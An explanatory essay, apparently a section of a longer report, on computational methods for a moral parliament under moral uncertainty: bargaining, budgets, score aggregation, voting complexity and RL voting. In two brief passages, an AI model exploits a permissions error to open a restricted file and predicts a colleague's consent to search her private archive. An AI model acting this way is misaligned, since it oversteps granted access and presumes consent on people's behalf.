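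Some of the answers are also open to dispute. Someone might think that an AI assistant should never use a permissions error to open a restricted file, however large the grant. If the answers to all the hard cases were reversed on such grounds, simulated bargaining would score close to zero on them and the rule-based prompt would do best. In Hank's case, the neighbour benefits only if Hank shares the money, and in the story he can use it however he likes. If he keeps it all, the neighbour loses a flower and gets nothing, which the Nash formula would not allow.

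A fairer test for a moral parliament would use decisions small enough to solve exactly. With ten yes-or-no choices and a stated score for every plan under every theory, a computer could find the Nash solution among the 1,024 plans and their mixtures. Researchers could then run each approximate method on the same decision and measure how much each theory's score drops from the exact solution. The scores and the disagreement point would determine the correct answers, so researchers would not have to judge each case.

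### Choosing a method

Determining whether a stored rule is good enough requires knowing how far its answer is from the one a bargain would give. But a system that already had the bargain's answer would not need the rule. The formula requires only an expected value, so an estimate will do, but the system still needs a way to produce that estimate. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to model how accurate each method is and how many resources it uses. They suggest training systems with rewards for both accuracy and efficiency, but whoever gives the rewards would need to know the accurate answers.

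The machine could spot-check the rule by running both the rule and the bargain on a random sample of cases, then recording how often they disagree and how much is lost when they do. Suppose that the rule goes wrong in 1% of cases, each error loses 10,000 points, and simulating a bargain takes resources worth 50 points. The rule then loses an average of 100 points per case, so it would be better to bargain every time. But a sample of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing no errors, which would lead the machine to trust the rule wrongly. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the problem, but would probably miss a rule that fails disastrously once in a million cases. Spot checks also compare the rule only with a simplified bargain, because the machine can't simulate the full parliament.

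Copying how people choose among these methods may not work either. Levine, Chater and colleagues think that people choose efficiently, but their theory has met with objections. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on it in June 2026. One of them, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that people's computational capacity does not by itself determine which kind of moral thinking they use. If so, the method people choose may not be the one that gives the best return on effort.

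A moral parliament also has to decide how many choices to consider together, a step the experiment's prompt left out. Jenny's choice between killing one person and letting two die is unusual and has high stakes, so a model following the prompt would simulate a bargain. But a Nash bargain over that choice alone leads to a coin flip. The bargaining instructions would add to this problem by ruling out trades between cases, since under them no answer sets a precedent and the parties can renegotiate each new case.

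A stored rule would do better here. If Jenny follows the common-sense theory on killing and the utilitarian theory on donations, she reaches the compromise that scores 9 under both theories. With 150 choices of each kind, the same rule would capture all the gains from trade without matching killings with donations. In a moral parliament, a general rule can therefore be closer to the ideal than bargaining over a single case, because the rule can include trades between cases. In Levine and colleagues' account, single-case bargaining is the closer of the two.

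This strongly supports approximation, since the better method also takes less computation. The rule works because the stakes in these choices are predictable, and it would fail if killing one person were the only way to save a million. A superintelligence could follow the rule as long as the stakes under each theory stayed within their usual range, and reopen the bargain when they did not. It would need only a rough estimate of the stakes in each new case, which is much easier to obtain than the result of the full bargain. The delegates would still have to know the typical stakes when they agreed on the rule.

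### When the bargainers are moral theories

Replacing people with moral theories changes several parts of the approach. Levine, Chater and colleagues name two conditions for bargaining: the parties can walk away freely, and no party can back out of an agreement on its own. A worker who can easily find another job has bargaining power because she can walk away from a bad offer. A moral theory has no such alternatives, so its bargaining power has to come from the disagreement point it is assigned and from credence. Including credence means adding the exponents p_i, which the formula for people leaves out.

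As Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge, bargaining theory favours the party with better alternatives, so it can justify terrible pay for a worker who has no other options. A moral parliament partly avoids this problem. Credence depends only on how plausible a theory is, so a theory doesn't lose influence by having poor alternatives, though an unfavourable disagreement point can still leave it with a worse deal.

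The second condition, that nobody can back out, depends on the decision-maker. Suppose the utilitarian delegates drop their support for a killing this year in return for a donation next year. If the decision-maker's credence in utilitarianism falls before then, a newly convened parliament might cancel the donation. The machine would have to record such agreements and honour them even after its credences change, or the delegates would have no reason to concede anything now for a benefit later.

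Consent also works differently. If the owner of a flowerbed waives his right to it, replacing a flower wrongs nobody, but a delegate for a theory that forbids killing cannot make a killing permissible by agreeing to it. The act is still wrong according to that theory, and the delegate agrees only because the theory gains more elsewhere. The machine therefore has to ask whether a delegate would accept an exception and also make sure that the theory receives what the delegate was promised.

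Simulated consent is harder to check when there is no real person behind it. In one of the hard cases, DeepSeek R1 predicted that an absent colleague, Chloe, would agree to an AI assistant retrieving a work email from her private archive, because the project's success would secure her job. Chloe can confirm or deny this when she returns. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) draws on research showing that egocentrism and other limits make people poor at imagining negotiations. A machine could make a similar mistake by exaggerating how readily the delegates for utilitarianism or Kantianism would give way, and no real party to the bargain could correct it. The closest substitute would be to ask people who hold each theory whether they would accept its delegates' concessions, though they might disagree among themselves.

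In other ways, theories are easier to work with than people. A decision might affect billions of people, while a parliament may need delegates for only twenty theories. Theories can also represent those who cannot bargain. Lloyd objects in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the psychological theory cannot easily explain many ordinary moral judgements, including those about animals and people who do not yet exist. This objection matters less for a parliament, because the delegates of a theory that values animals' welfare can negotiate for them.

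Another question is whether a bargain is the right ideal to approximate. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, two of the 2025 paper's co-authors, favour a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier note that other moral theories can be combined with the efficient use of limited resources in the same way. Their example is global consequentialism, which judges rules and motives as well as acts by their consequences.

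A machine can also approximate the parliament's rivals. One of them picks the plan with the highest expected choiceworthiness, and because it adds up scores, it can settle unrelated choices one at a time without losing anything. Defenders of approximation therefore need a further reason to prefer the bargain, such as its resistance to fanaticism or the lack of a common scale for comparing moral theories. They also have to show that this advantage remains in a version the machine has enough computing power to run.

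## The case for dividing resources or adding scores instead of bargaining

Two simpler methods avoid a central bargain. One gives each theory a share of the decision-maker's money and time, which its delegate can spend without asking the others. The other puts the theories' scores on a common scale and adds them up. Both let a machine split a large decision into parts that it can handle one at a time.

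### A budget for each theory

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the example of Jane, who is giving away her fortune. One of her moral theories favours deworming pills for children abroad, and the other favours soup kitchens near her home. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, and they point out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy already divides its funds among several "worldviews" in a similar way.

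Under the general theory, called the moral marketplace, if Jane has 60% credence in a moral theory, that theory's delegate owns 60% of her money. The delegates can spend their shares as they like or make deals, but they make a deal only if all its parties gain. When several deals meet this condition, the Nash bargaining solution picks one, with the proportional split as the disagreement point. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), Lloyd defends a similar theory that needs only each moral theory's ranking of the possible deals. It finds the lowest rank that any delegate gives each deal, then picks the deal for which that rank is highest.

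When delegates have nothing to trade, the joint problem splits into a separate problem for each theory. Each delegate has one theory and one budget, so it can plan by working backwards from its last choice, which the full parliament cannot do. With twenty theories, twenty computers could work on the problems at once. Some problems may still be hard because one theory's projects can interact, but no delegate has to weigh its plans against everyone else's.

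The method also limits fanaticism without comparing scores across theories. Plant imagines a religion in which converting one person is worth as much as saving a billion lives. If the decision-maker's credence in the religion is one in a million, its delegate gets one dollar in every million, however high the stakes are according to the religion.

Lloyd gives an example in which a single trade helps both sides. A decision-maker with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of money to spend now on project D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on project E or F. According to the first theory, each unit scores 10 if spent on D, 2 on E and 1 on F. According to the second, it scores 1 on D, 2 on E and 10 on F. Each theory's delegate controls 50 units each time.

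| | Spent on D | Spent on E | Spent on F | Score by each theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 100 | 50 | 750 |
| Trade | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,100 |

If the second delegate moves one unit from E to D now, the first theory gains 8 points and the second loses 1. If the first delegate later moves one unit from E to F, the second theory gains 8 and the first loses 1. Each theory gains 7 points from the two moves together, and 50 such exchanges raise both scores from 750 to 1,100. The delegates can find this trade by comparing a few numbers, without scoring every way of dividing the money. But they must know about the later money, and what it could buy, before they spend the first 100 units.

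### Effects on other theories' projects

Separate budgets work badly when one delegate's spending undoes another's. In a second example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. The utilitarian delegate funds fertility treatment and the anti-natalist delegate funds contraception, which cancel out. Bed nets against malaria have some value under both theories. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and bed nets, the utilitarian score is 10f − 10c + 3m and the anti-natalist score is −10f + 10c + 3m. Separate spending scores 0 under both theories, while spending everything on bed nets scores 3 under both. But whatever the other delegate does, each delegate gets a higher score under its own theory by funding its favourite charity, so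 they need a binding contract to reach the better result.

Plant notes that a deal may fail when the shares are very unequal. A delegate with £1,000 might rather let a rival with £1 undo a little of its work than give up its favourite project. But on Jane's scores, a smaller deal would help. If each delegate moved £1 to bed nets, the fertility and contraception work would lose equal amounts, and both theories would gain from the £2 spent on nets. A machine therefore has to search for partial deals as well as complete ones.

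Lloyd thinks payments between delegates can deal with harmful side effects. If one delegate's project harms the aims of another delegate's theory, the second delegate can offer to pay the first to choose a different project. The first delegate then has to take the harm into account, because going ahead means giving up the payment. This applies the Coase theorem, an economics result about parties who can bargain freely and at no cost.

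In the online discussion of *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a reader objected that this makes the victims pay the polluters. It also invites extortion, since a delegate that hardly cares which of two projects it funds could threaten to fund the harmful one. Some fringe theories might have only important aims that most other theories consider harmful, so nobody could buy off their delegates. This last objection is serious for a superintelligence, because causing harm often takes fewer resources than preventing it. One per cent of its resources might be enough to release a deadly virus. The reader suggested letting a large majority block such acts, perhaps by a vote, which would bring back part of the parliament.

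### Shared risks and the number of possible deals

Delegates with separate budgets may also neglect things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes the same problem among people. Everyone might be better off if they all paid for something they value for moral reasons, such as ending factory farming, but each person does better by spending on private goods.

Suppose that ten equally credible theories each have a delegate with 10 units of resources. A unit spent on a theory's own project scores 1 by that theory and nothing by the others, while a unit spent on preventing pandemics scores 0.3 by all ten. If the delegates act alone, they fund their own theories' projects, and the result scores 10 by each theory. If they all spent everything on preventing pandemics, the result would score 30 by each theory.

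No pair of delegates can get there by trading. If two delegates each move one unit to pandemics, each theory gains 0.6 from the two units, but each of the two delegates gives up 1. Three delegates would gain only 0.9 each, so a deal needs at least four to be worthwhile. Every delegate would also prefer that the others make the deal without it. If the other nine put all their money into pandemics, the tenth could spend its own money on its own project and score 37.

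With twenty theories there are 190 pairs of delegates but more than a million groups of two or more, and each group could make many different deals. A deal within one group can also harm a theory outside it. Finding the best outcome when the marketplace allows every possible deal means solving a Nash bargaining problem over complete plans, just as in the full parliament. The marketplace saves computation only if the machine limits the search, for example to trades between pairs. Trading in pairs keeps the parliament's resistance to fanaticism and still needs no common scale, but it produces only the compromises that two delegates can find between them.

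### Choices that cannot be divided

Money can be split 90 to 10, but many choices are all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider someone who can push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. She has 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. They suggest two ways to extend the marketplace to such cases.

In the first, each delegate's chance of deciding equals the credence in its theory, and the delegates can make contracts before the draw. Here they have nothing to trade, so the man faces a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The second works like Newberry and Ord's device, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the most likely option wins. The man is then safe, but the minority theory gets nothing.

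The chance to make contracts does allow some compromises. In another of their cases, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, while leaving both open saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. Splitting the bricks between the shafts would kill every animal, so a literal division of resources is the worst option. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credences, a draw would give them expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Leaving both shafts open gives them 18 and 9, so the delegates agree on that. (The authors' own table has 16 and 8, which leads to the same choice.)

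Lloyd also lets delegates trade their chances, so a delegate with little at stake in one choice can give up its chance there for a better chance in another. When many small choices are each settled by a separate draw, the results come close to a proportional division. Indivisibility therefore matters most for a few large decisions, such as whether to release a technology that nobody could recall.

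### Deals made on old evidence

Trades over time raise a problem that the writer Wei Dai described in 2014 and returned to in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. Dai imagined a total utilitarian and an egoist who once thought there was an even chance that the universe could support practically unlimited computation. The utilitarian cares far more about having money if the universe is vast, because more would be at stake. Both could therefore expect to gain from a deal in which the utilitarian pays the egoist $1 million if the universe turns out to be limited and receives $100,000 if it turns out to be vast.

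Delegates in one person's parliament could make the same deal. Cosmologists now think that the universe can support only a limited amount of computation, roughly 10^120 operations. A person whose delegates had made the deal would have to stop acting on her concern for the far future, even though she still found utilitarianism just as plausible. Dai acknowledges that a total utilitarian might have reasons to reject this argument. Banning such deals also has a drawback, because every theory expects to benefit from them when they are made.

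Lloyd answers that the decision-maker should follow the contracts the delegates would have made if they had always had her present evidence and credences. Otherwise she would be under the "dead hand of her past evidence". This rule cancels Dai's deal, because delegates who knew that the universe was limited would not have bet on its size.

The same rule undermines insurance. In one of Lloyd's examples, there is a 20% chance that more money will arrive, and a rival theory would spend its share on a project that is terrible by the first theory's standards. The first theory's delegate gives up 50 points now in return for a promise that about half of the rival's future share will go to something else. If the money arrives and the decision-maker keeps to the original contract, the promise is worth 429 points to the first theory. If she recalculates the contract as though the money had always been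 certain to come, the promise is worth only 86. A 20% chance of 429 points is worth about 86, which justifies giving up 50, but a 20% chance of 86 is worth only about 17, so a delegate who foresaw the recalculation would refuse the deal. In Lloyd's model, delegates still make such deals because they falsely believe that the decision-maker will enforce all future contracts.

The rule also takes a lot of computation. For each new choice, the machine has to model again every choice it has faced so far, using its latest evidence and credences. The alternative is to record old contracts and honour them, which leaves Dai's problem unsolved.

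### Adding scores on a common scale

The other replacement is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. If the theories do not come with a common scale, the machine can create one by giving every theory's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. It does this by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The total for plan a is then

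Σ p_i u_i(a) / σ_i, summed over i = 1, …, n,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of theory i's scores across the available plans, and p_i and u_i(a) are the credence and the choiceworthiness as before. If all of a theory's scores double, so does its standard deviation, and the total stays the same.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that once the scale is fixed, dividing up a decision makes no difference as long as every theory treats the choices as separable. A theory does so if the value it gives an answer to one choice does not depend on the answers to the others. A plan's total is then the sum of the totals for its answers, so the best plan combines the best answer to each choice. For 300 yes-or-no choices, the machine makes 300 comparisons instead of examining every combination, and Jenny would reach her compromise by making two separate decisions.

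The machine has to set the scale using all the choices together. If it worked out a new scale for each yes-or-no choice, every theory with a preference would have the same scaled stake in that choice. The side with more credence would then always win, even if the choice hardly mattered to the theories on that side.

Finding the overall scale can still take little computation. If the choices are separable and the machine counts every combination of answers equally, the variance across all plans is the sum of the variances for the separate choices. A yes-or-no choice with s points at stake contributes s²/4, so the machine needs only 300 stakes from each theory.

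But the machine has to include every choice when it sets the scale. Suppose each of the 300 choices makes a difference of 1 point under some theory, giving a standard deviation of about 8.7. If another choice then turns up that makes a difference of 100 points, the standard deviation rises to about 51, and the theory's influence on each of the other choices falls to about a sixth of its previous level. A machine that had settled the first 300 choices without foreseeing the last one would have used the wrong scale.

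Even an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, with four applications. His credence is divided between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The last two columns give the totals of the scaled scores for equal credences, first without the application for experiments on rats and then with it.

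| Application | All-species score | Humans-only score | Total without rat experiments | Total with rat experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 4.67 | 2.45 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 4.90 | 0.71 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 | 5.68 | 2.42 |
| Experiments on rats | −50 | 0 | – | −1.76 |

Abdullah should fund eradicating the disease if nobody applies to do the rat experiments, but switch to cash transfers if somebody does. The experiments' very low score of −50 widens the spread of the all-species scores, so the differences among the other three applications count for less under that theory.

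Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across undominated options, those for which no alternative is better by one theory and at least as good by all the others. The rat experiments would then have no effect. This fix could require a lot of computation from a superintelligence. It would have to work out which of its plans are undominated, and it could no longer find the variance by adding up the variances of the separate choices, because the undominated plans need not include every combination of answers.

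Giving every theory's scores the same spread also does not show that the scores are comparable. Lloyd argues that there is no plausible exchange rate between some theories. Suppose the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. Total happiness rises by 6 billion times the old average, and average happiness falls by half the old average. If a unit of total happiness counts as much as a unit of average happiness, the gain is 12 billion times the loss. Giving average happiness a much greater weight would make it dominate in other cases, such as when adding a billion people lowers the average by 0.1%. Equalising the spread stipulates an exchange rate, and the grant-making example shows that this rate can change with the list of options.

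### Fanaticism and the trimmed mean

Equal spread prevents a theory from dominating just because it assigns enormous numbers to everything, but a theory can still have a large influence on the few choices that matter most to it. Suppose one theory has 99% credence and an equal stake in each of 10,000 yes-or-no choices, while another has 1% credence and a stake in only one of them. The second theory narrowly wins that choice, with a weighted stake of 0.02 against 0.0198. This seems fair, since the second theory's delegate could have offered its share of influence over the other 9,999 choices in exchange for this one.

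Fanaticism is a greater danger when the scores already have a common scale and the machine adds them without adjustment. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, but there is a 50% chance that they are out. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores the left room −1 and the right room −2. It has 1% credence in a theory based on duties, which scores them −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes to the right room even though the theory in which it has 99% credence favors the left.

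Szabo and colleagues propose a trimmed mean instead. For each option, the robot leaves out the theories that give it the lowest scores and those that give it the highest, up to a total credence of k at each end. If k is 10%, the duty-based theory drops out and the robot goes left. They prove that theories with a combined credence of k or less can no longer dominate every possible set of rivals, though theories with slightly more still can. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median score, which rules out fanaticism completely but lets any theory with more than half the credence decide everything.

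Trimming has two drawbacks. With k at 10%, a theory with 9% credence cannot stop a plan that is catastrophic under that theory alone. Trimming also loses the main computational advantage of adding scores, because the machine can no longer safely judge projects one at a time. In the earlier example, three theories each have a third of the credence, and each of three projects loses 10 points under a different theory and gains 1 under the other two. Adding the scores gives −8 for each project, so the machine rejects all three. If it trims a third of the credence from each end, only a score of 1 remains for each project, so it accepts all three when it considers them separately, and every theory ends up worse off, as with separate votes.

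### What happens to compromise

Adding scores leads to a divided budget only when there is some reason for one other than compromise itself, such as each charity achieving less with every further dollar. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in one on which the reverse is true. Kaczmarek and colleagues calculate that every percentage point of her money moved to deworming raises the total by 0.8, so all of it should go there. If her credence in the first theory fell from 51% to 49%, all of her money would switch from deworming to soup kitchens.

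Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that this is much of a loss. When the scores rise in proportion to the money spent, the Nash formula gives the same value to splitting the money as to giving it all to one charity chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss. They do not think people who want to split their donations would generally accept the coin toss. The moral marketplace does better in one respect, because each delegate gets an actual share of the money. But it too can use a lottery when the delegates cannot divide what they are deciding about.

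## How hard it is to vote over a vast set of plans

A parliament that votes needs ballots from its delegates and a rule for turning them into a decision. When the list of plans is short, most familiar rules require only counting. Under plurality voting, each delegate names one plan. Under approval voting, it names every plan it finds good enough. Under the Borda count, it ranks all m plans, and the first gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on down to zero. For 1,000 plans and twenty theories, a Borda count requires adding 20,000 numbers weighted by credence.

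Proportional chances voting, in which a plan's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, takes even less work because each delegate names only one plan. Almost all the work in this version of the parliament is therefore in the negotiation before the vote.

Some voting rules are hard to compute even when every delegate has ranked every plan. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give two classic examples, Kemeny's rule and Dodgson's rule. Both must produce a result even when the majority's preferences form a cycle.

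Kemeny's rule selects the ranking of all the plans that has the fewest disagreements with the delegates' rankings, counted pair by pair. Twenty plans can be ranked in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. A machine doesn't have to try them all, but it has to decide which majorities to override so that no cycle remains. Overriding one majority may break several cycles at once, so the machine can't deal with the cycles separately, and finding the set of overrides that adds the fewest disagreements is NP-hard.

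Dodgson's rule picks the plan that needs the fewest swaps of adjacent plans in the delegates' rankings to beat every other plan in a head-to-head majority vote. That number of swaps is the plan's score. *Socially Desirable Approximations for Dodgson's Voting Rule*, by Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, gives an example in which one of five options loses to two rivals. Two swaps in one voter's ranking lift it past both rivals, and two more in another voter's ranking give it the last vote it needs, so its score is four. With many plans and voters, the machine has to find the combination of changes to the rankings that uses the fewest swaps, when each change helps against a different set of rivals. This resembles covering a long list of jobs with as few workers as possible, and both problems are NP-hard.

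A moral parliament has little reason to use either rule. If one theory has 51% of the credence, the plan it ranks first beats every other plan head to head, so both rules select that plan. Newberry and Ord chose proportional chances voting to keep a bare majority from having such power. The more serious difficulty is that a parliament may have too many plans to list.

### Ballots for plans made of many choices

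*Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Lang and Xia, 2016) describes how Californians also voted on 11 propositions on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Eleven yes-or-no questions have 2,048 possible combinations of answers, which a patient voter could barely rank. Three hundred questions have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, which nobody could rank, so each delegate needs a compact way to describe its preferences.

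One widely studied way to describe a delegate's preferences is a CP-net (conditional preference network). It records what the delegate prefers on each choice, given the answers to the few other choices that affect that preference. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) gives the example of a dinner. A diner prefers meat to fish whatever the wine, red wine with meat, and white wine with fish. These three statements imply a ranking of all four dinners, from best to worst: meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, fish with red. If each of 300 yes-or-no choices depends on at most two others, a delegate can describe its preferences in at most 1,200 statements.

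But a CP-net doesn't record how strongly a delegate prefers one answer to another, so it can't supply the scores for the Nash formula. It also leaves some plans unranked against each other. If a delegate wants a yes on each of two unrelated choices, its CP-net doesn't determine whether getting only the first yes is better than getting only the second.

Lukasiewicz and Malizia worked out how hard it is to compare plans when several agents each have a CP-net. They considered Pareto voting, in which one plan beats another if every agent prefers it, and majority voting, in which it wins if most agents do. The table gives their results for yes-or-no choices whose dependencies do not form a loop.

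| Question | Pareto voting | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Does this plan beat that one? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this plan unbeaten? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Is there an unbeaten plan? | Always yes | Second level |
| Does this plan beat all others? | Easy | Second level |
| Does any plan beat all others? | Easy | Second level or slightly above |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. For a co-NP-complete problem, "no" answers are quick to check, because a single plan that beats the one in question is enough to prove them. "Second level" refers to a class of problems that involve one search inside another. To find a plan that no majority would replace, a machine has to search for a candidate and then search all the other plans for one that beats it. Such problems would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve every NP problem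 instantly.

Pareto voting is easier partly because its standard is so easy to meet. Any delegate's favourite plan is unbeaten, since that delegate would object to every change, and a machine can find the favourite quickly by settling the choices in order. But choosing that plan lets one delegate decide. Some of the difficulty in the table also comes from the CP-nets themselves, because checking whether even one delegate prefers one plan to another can require searching for a long chain of small improvements. If a delegate can score any plan, that comparison takes only two scores, but the machine must still search for an unbeaten plan.

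### One issue at a time

One shortcut is to vote on each choice separately. A hundred delegates can settle 300 choices with 30,000 yes-or-no votes, without anyone examining a complete plan. *OPRA* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes a working online system that does this. Users can submit a CP-net in advance or wait for the result on one issue before voting on the next.

Suppose three delegates with equal credence vote on three projects. Their favourite plans are YYN, YNY and NYY, where Y means building a project and N means leaving it out. Each project gets two votes, so the parliament chooses YYY, which is nobody's first choice. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) discusses such cases as the paradox of multiple elections.

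How bad this is depends on facts that the votes leave out, and the yes-or-no votes are the same in all three of the following cases. If the projects draw on a reservoir that can supply only two of them, YYY may be the worst plan under all three theories. But suppose the projects are unrelated, and each theory gains 1 point from each project it favours and loses 1 from the project it opposes. YYY then scores 1 by every theory. Choosing at random among the three theories' favourite plans would score only two thirds of a point on average, so YYY is a good compromise. If each theory instead loses 10 points from the project it opposes, YYY scores −8 by every theory, as before.

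Voting in sequence helps with the reservoir, because delegates who know that two projects have passed can reject the third. But the order of the votes then affects the result. If the delegates vote for whatever looks best to them at each stage, the project that comes up first always passes, and the delegate who opposes it loses out.

Sequential voting works best when the choices can be ordered so that no delegate's view on an earlier choice depends on a later one. Lukasiewicz and Malizia consider this requirement quite restrictive. One theory might support a dam only if the residents receive compensation, while another might support paying them only if the dam goes ahead. The first theory's delegate needs to settle the compensation before the dam, and the second theory's delegate needs the reverse. The parliament could combine the two choices into one vote with four options, but combining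 long chains of such dependencies would make the ballot enormous again.

A parliament might let the delegates vote on the finished package as a check. In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) study when the package would fail, a problem known as Anscombe's paradox. In their example, three of five voters each want a yes on a different one of three issues and a no on the other two, while the remaining two voters want a yes on everything. Every issue passes by three votes to two, but the first three voters each disagree with two of the three results, so they would reject the package. If one of the results is changed to a no, four of the five voters agree with most of the package.

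Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that some package always survives the final vote while following the majority on more than half the issues, and they give a polynomial-time method for finding one. With 301 issues, this can mean going against the majority on as many as 150. In general, it is NP-hard to determine whether a package that goes against the majority on even one fewer issue would survive. Their model treats all issues as equally important, while a moral theory may give one issue more weight than all the others combined.

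### When preferences have a simple structure

Voting gets easier when the delegates' preferences follow a pattern. The best-known pattern is single-peakedness, in which the plans lie along a line and each delegate, comparing two plans on the same side of its favourite, prefers the closer one. Majority cycles cannot occur under this pattern, and a machine can take the median of the delegates' favourites to find a plan that no majority would replace. Another pattern is single-crossing, in which the delegates lie along a line and, for any two plans, a single point separates those who prefer one from those who prefer the other.

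Some moral disagreements fit this description. For example, each theory might have a preferred share of the budget to spend on future generations, and like other shares less the further they are from it. But a theory can also prefer both extremes to the middle. It might want a flood barrier built fully or not at all, because half a barrier would cost a lot and protect nobody. Choosing the median also does not give theories influence in proportion to their credence. If a theory with 51% credence favours a share of 10% and a theory with 49% credence favours 90%, the median is 10%.

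Plans made of many choices rarely lie along a single line. Elkind and colleagues point out that preferences that are single-peaked in several dimensions can still produce cycles. Under one definition they consider, any set of rankings of up to 65,536 plans counts as single-peaked in five dimensions. Almost any disagreement meets that condition, so it can't make the voting much easier.

Separability is the most useful condition for issue-by-issue voting, which needs a weaker form of it than adding scores does. *Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (2023) defines this form as requiring that a voter's order of preference on each issue stay the same whatever happens on the others, though the strength of the preference can vary. A theory that prohibits lying often meets this condition, because it treats the lie as wrong whatever else the plan contains. A theory that values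 equality often doesn't, because whether one region should get a hospital depends on what the other regions get. Separability doesn't prevent losses like the −8 above, where the theories had separable preferences but very unequal stakes.

Other conditions limit how much the delegates disagree. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite earlier proofs that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters of the voters, or if every two voters differ on less than about 41% of the issues. Moral theories might meet both conditions across all of a superintelligence's choices, because they agree about many everyday matters. But although adding hundreds of uncontroversial issues to the agenda would prevent the paradox, the delegates would still be just as divided over the few choices that made a parliament necessary.

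### Theories that vote at every step

A machine acting in the world may have to make thousands of small choices in sequence. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to take the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) replaced the single reward with a score from each moral theory and had the theories vote on every action.

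They tried two voting methods. In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory and learns by competing with the others. Every network starts with the same budget of votes and can spend any amount of it at each step for or against each action. The machine weights the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy, not to the Nash bargaining solution.

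Variance voting removes the strategy. In situation s, the machine takes the action a with the highest value of

Σ p_i (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) / σ_i, summed over i = 1, …, n.

Here Q_i(s, a) is the expected total future choiceworthiness, according to theory i, if the agent takes action a in situation s and then keeps following the joint vote. The average of these values over the available actions is μ_i(s), and σ_i measures their typical spread across the situations the agent meets. This is the equal-variance method for adding scores, applied one step at a time.

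The agents faced versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit between one and ten people unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. In a second version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the duty-based theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as especially bad.

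| Test | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Classic version | The theory with more credence wins, however many people are at risk | The agent diverts the trolley more readily when more people are at risk |
| Three options | The agent almost never takes the compromise | The agent takes the compromise when credences are similar |
| Adding a disastrous option that neither theory wants | No effect | The agent does nothing more often |

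The compromise in the three-option version is to divert the trolley towards two people. With ten people at risk, this secures 8 of the 9 points at stake under utilitarianism and 3 of the 4 under the duty-based theory. Nash voting did not select it because each theory's voting strategy was based on a known opponent and put the whole budget on the theory's favourite option. Some compromises appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the strategies without information about which opponent they faced. The stakes also had some effect on the results of Nash voting when one budget had to cover two trolley problems, since a theory's votes could be saved for the second.

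Voting on single steps can go wrong, as it did in another test, where the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. With Q-learning, a standard training method, the utilitarian side voted for the lie as though it would also control the next step, then lost the vote on pushing. The agent often lied and saved nobody, which is worse than doing nothing under the duty-based theory and no better under utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman largely fixed this by basing each theory's forecasts on what the joint vote would choose later.

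Variance voting takes little compute. Once the spreads of the theories' scores are fixed, it is equivalent to training an agent on one weighted sum of those scores, so it adds scores rather than having the theories bargain. Nash voting lets delegates act strategically, but its training often failed to converge. When two of the three-option problems came in a row, Ecoffet and Lehman could not tell whether a stable outcome existed. They used small networks with barely tuned settings, each trained for less than a day on one processor, so the failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could manage. Neither method lets the theories make binding deals, which is how a parliament's delegates would normally reach a compromise.

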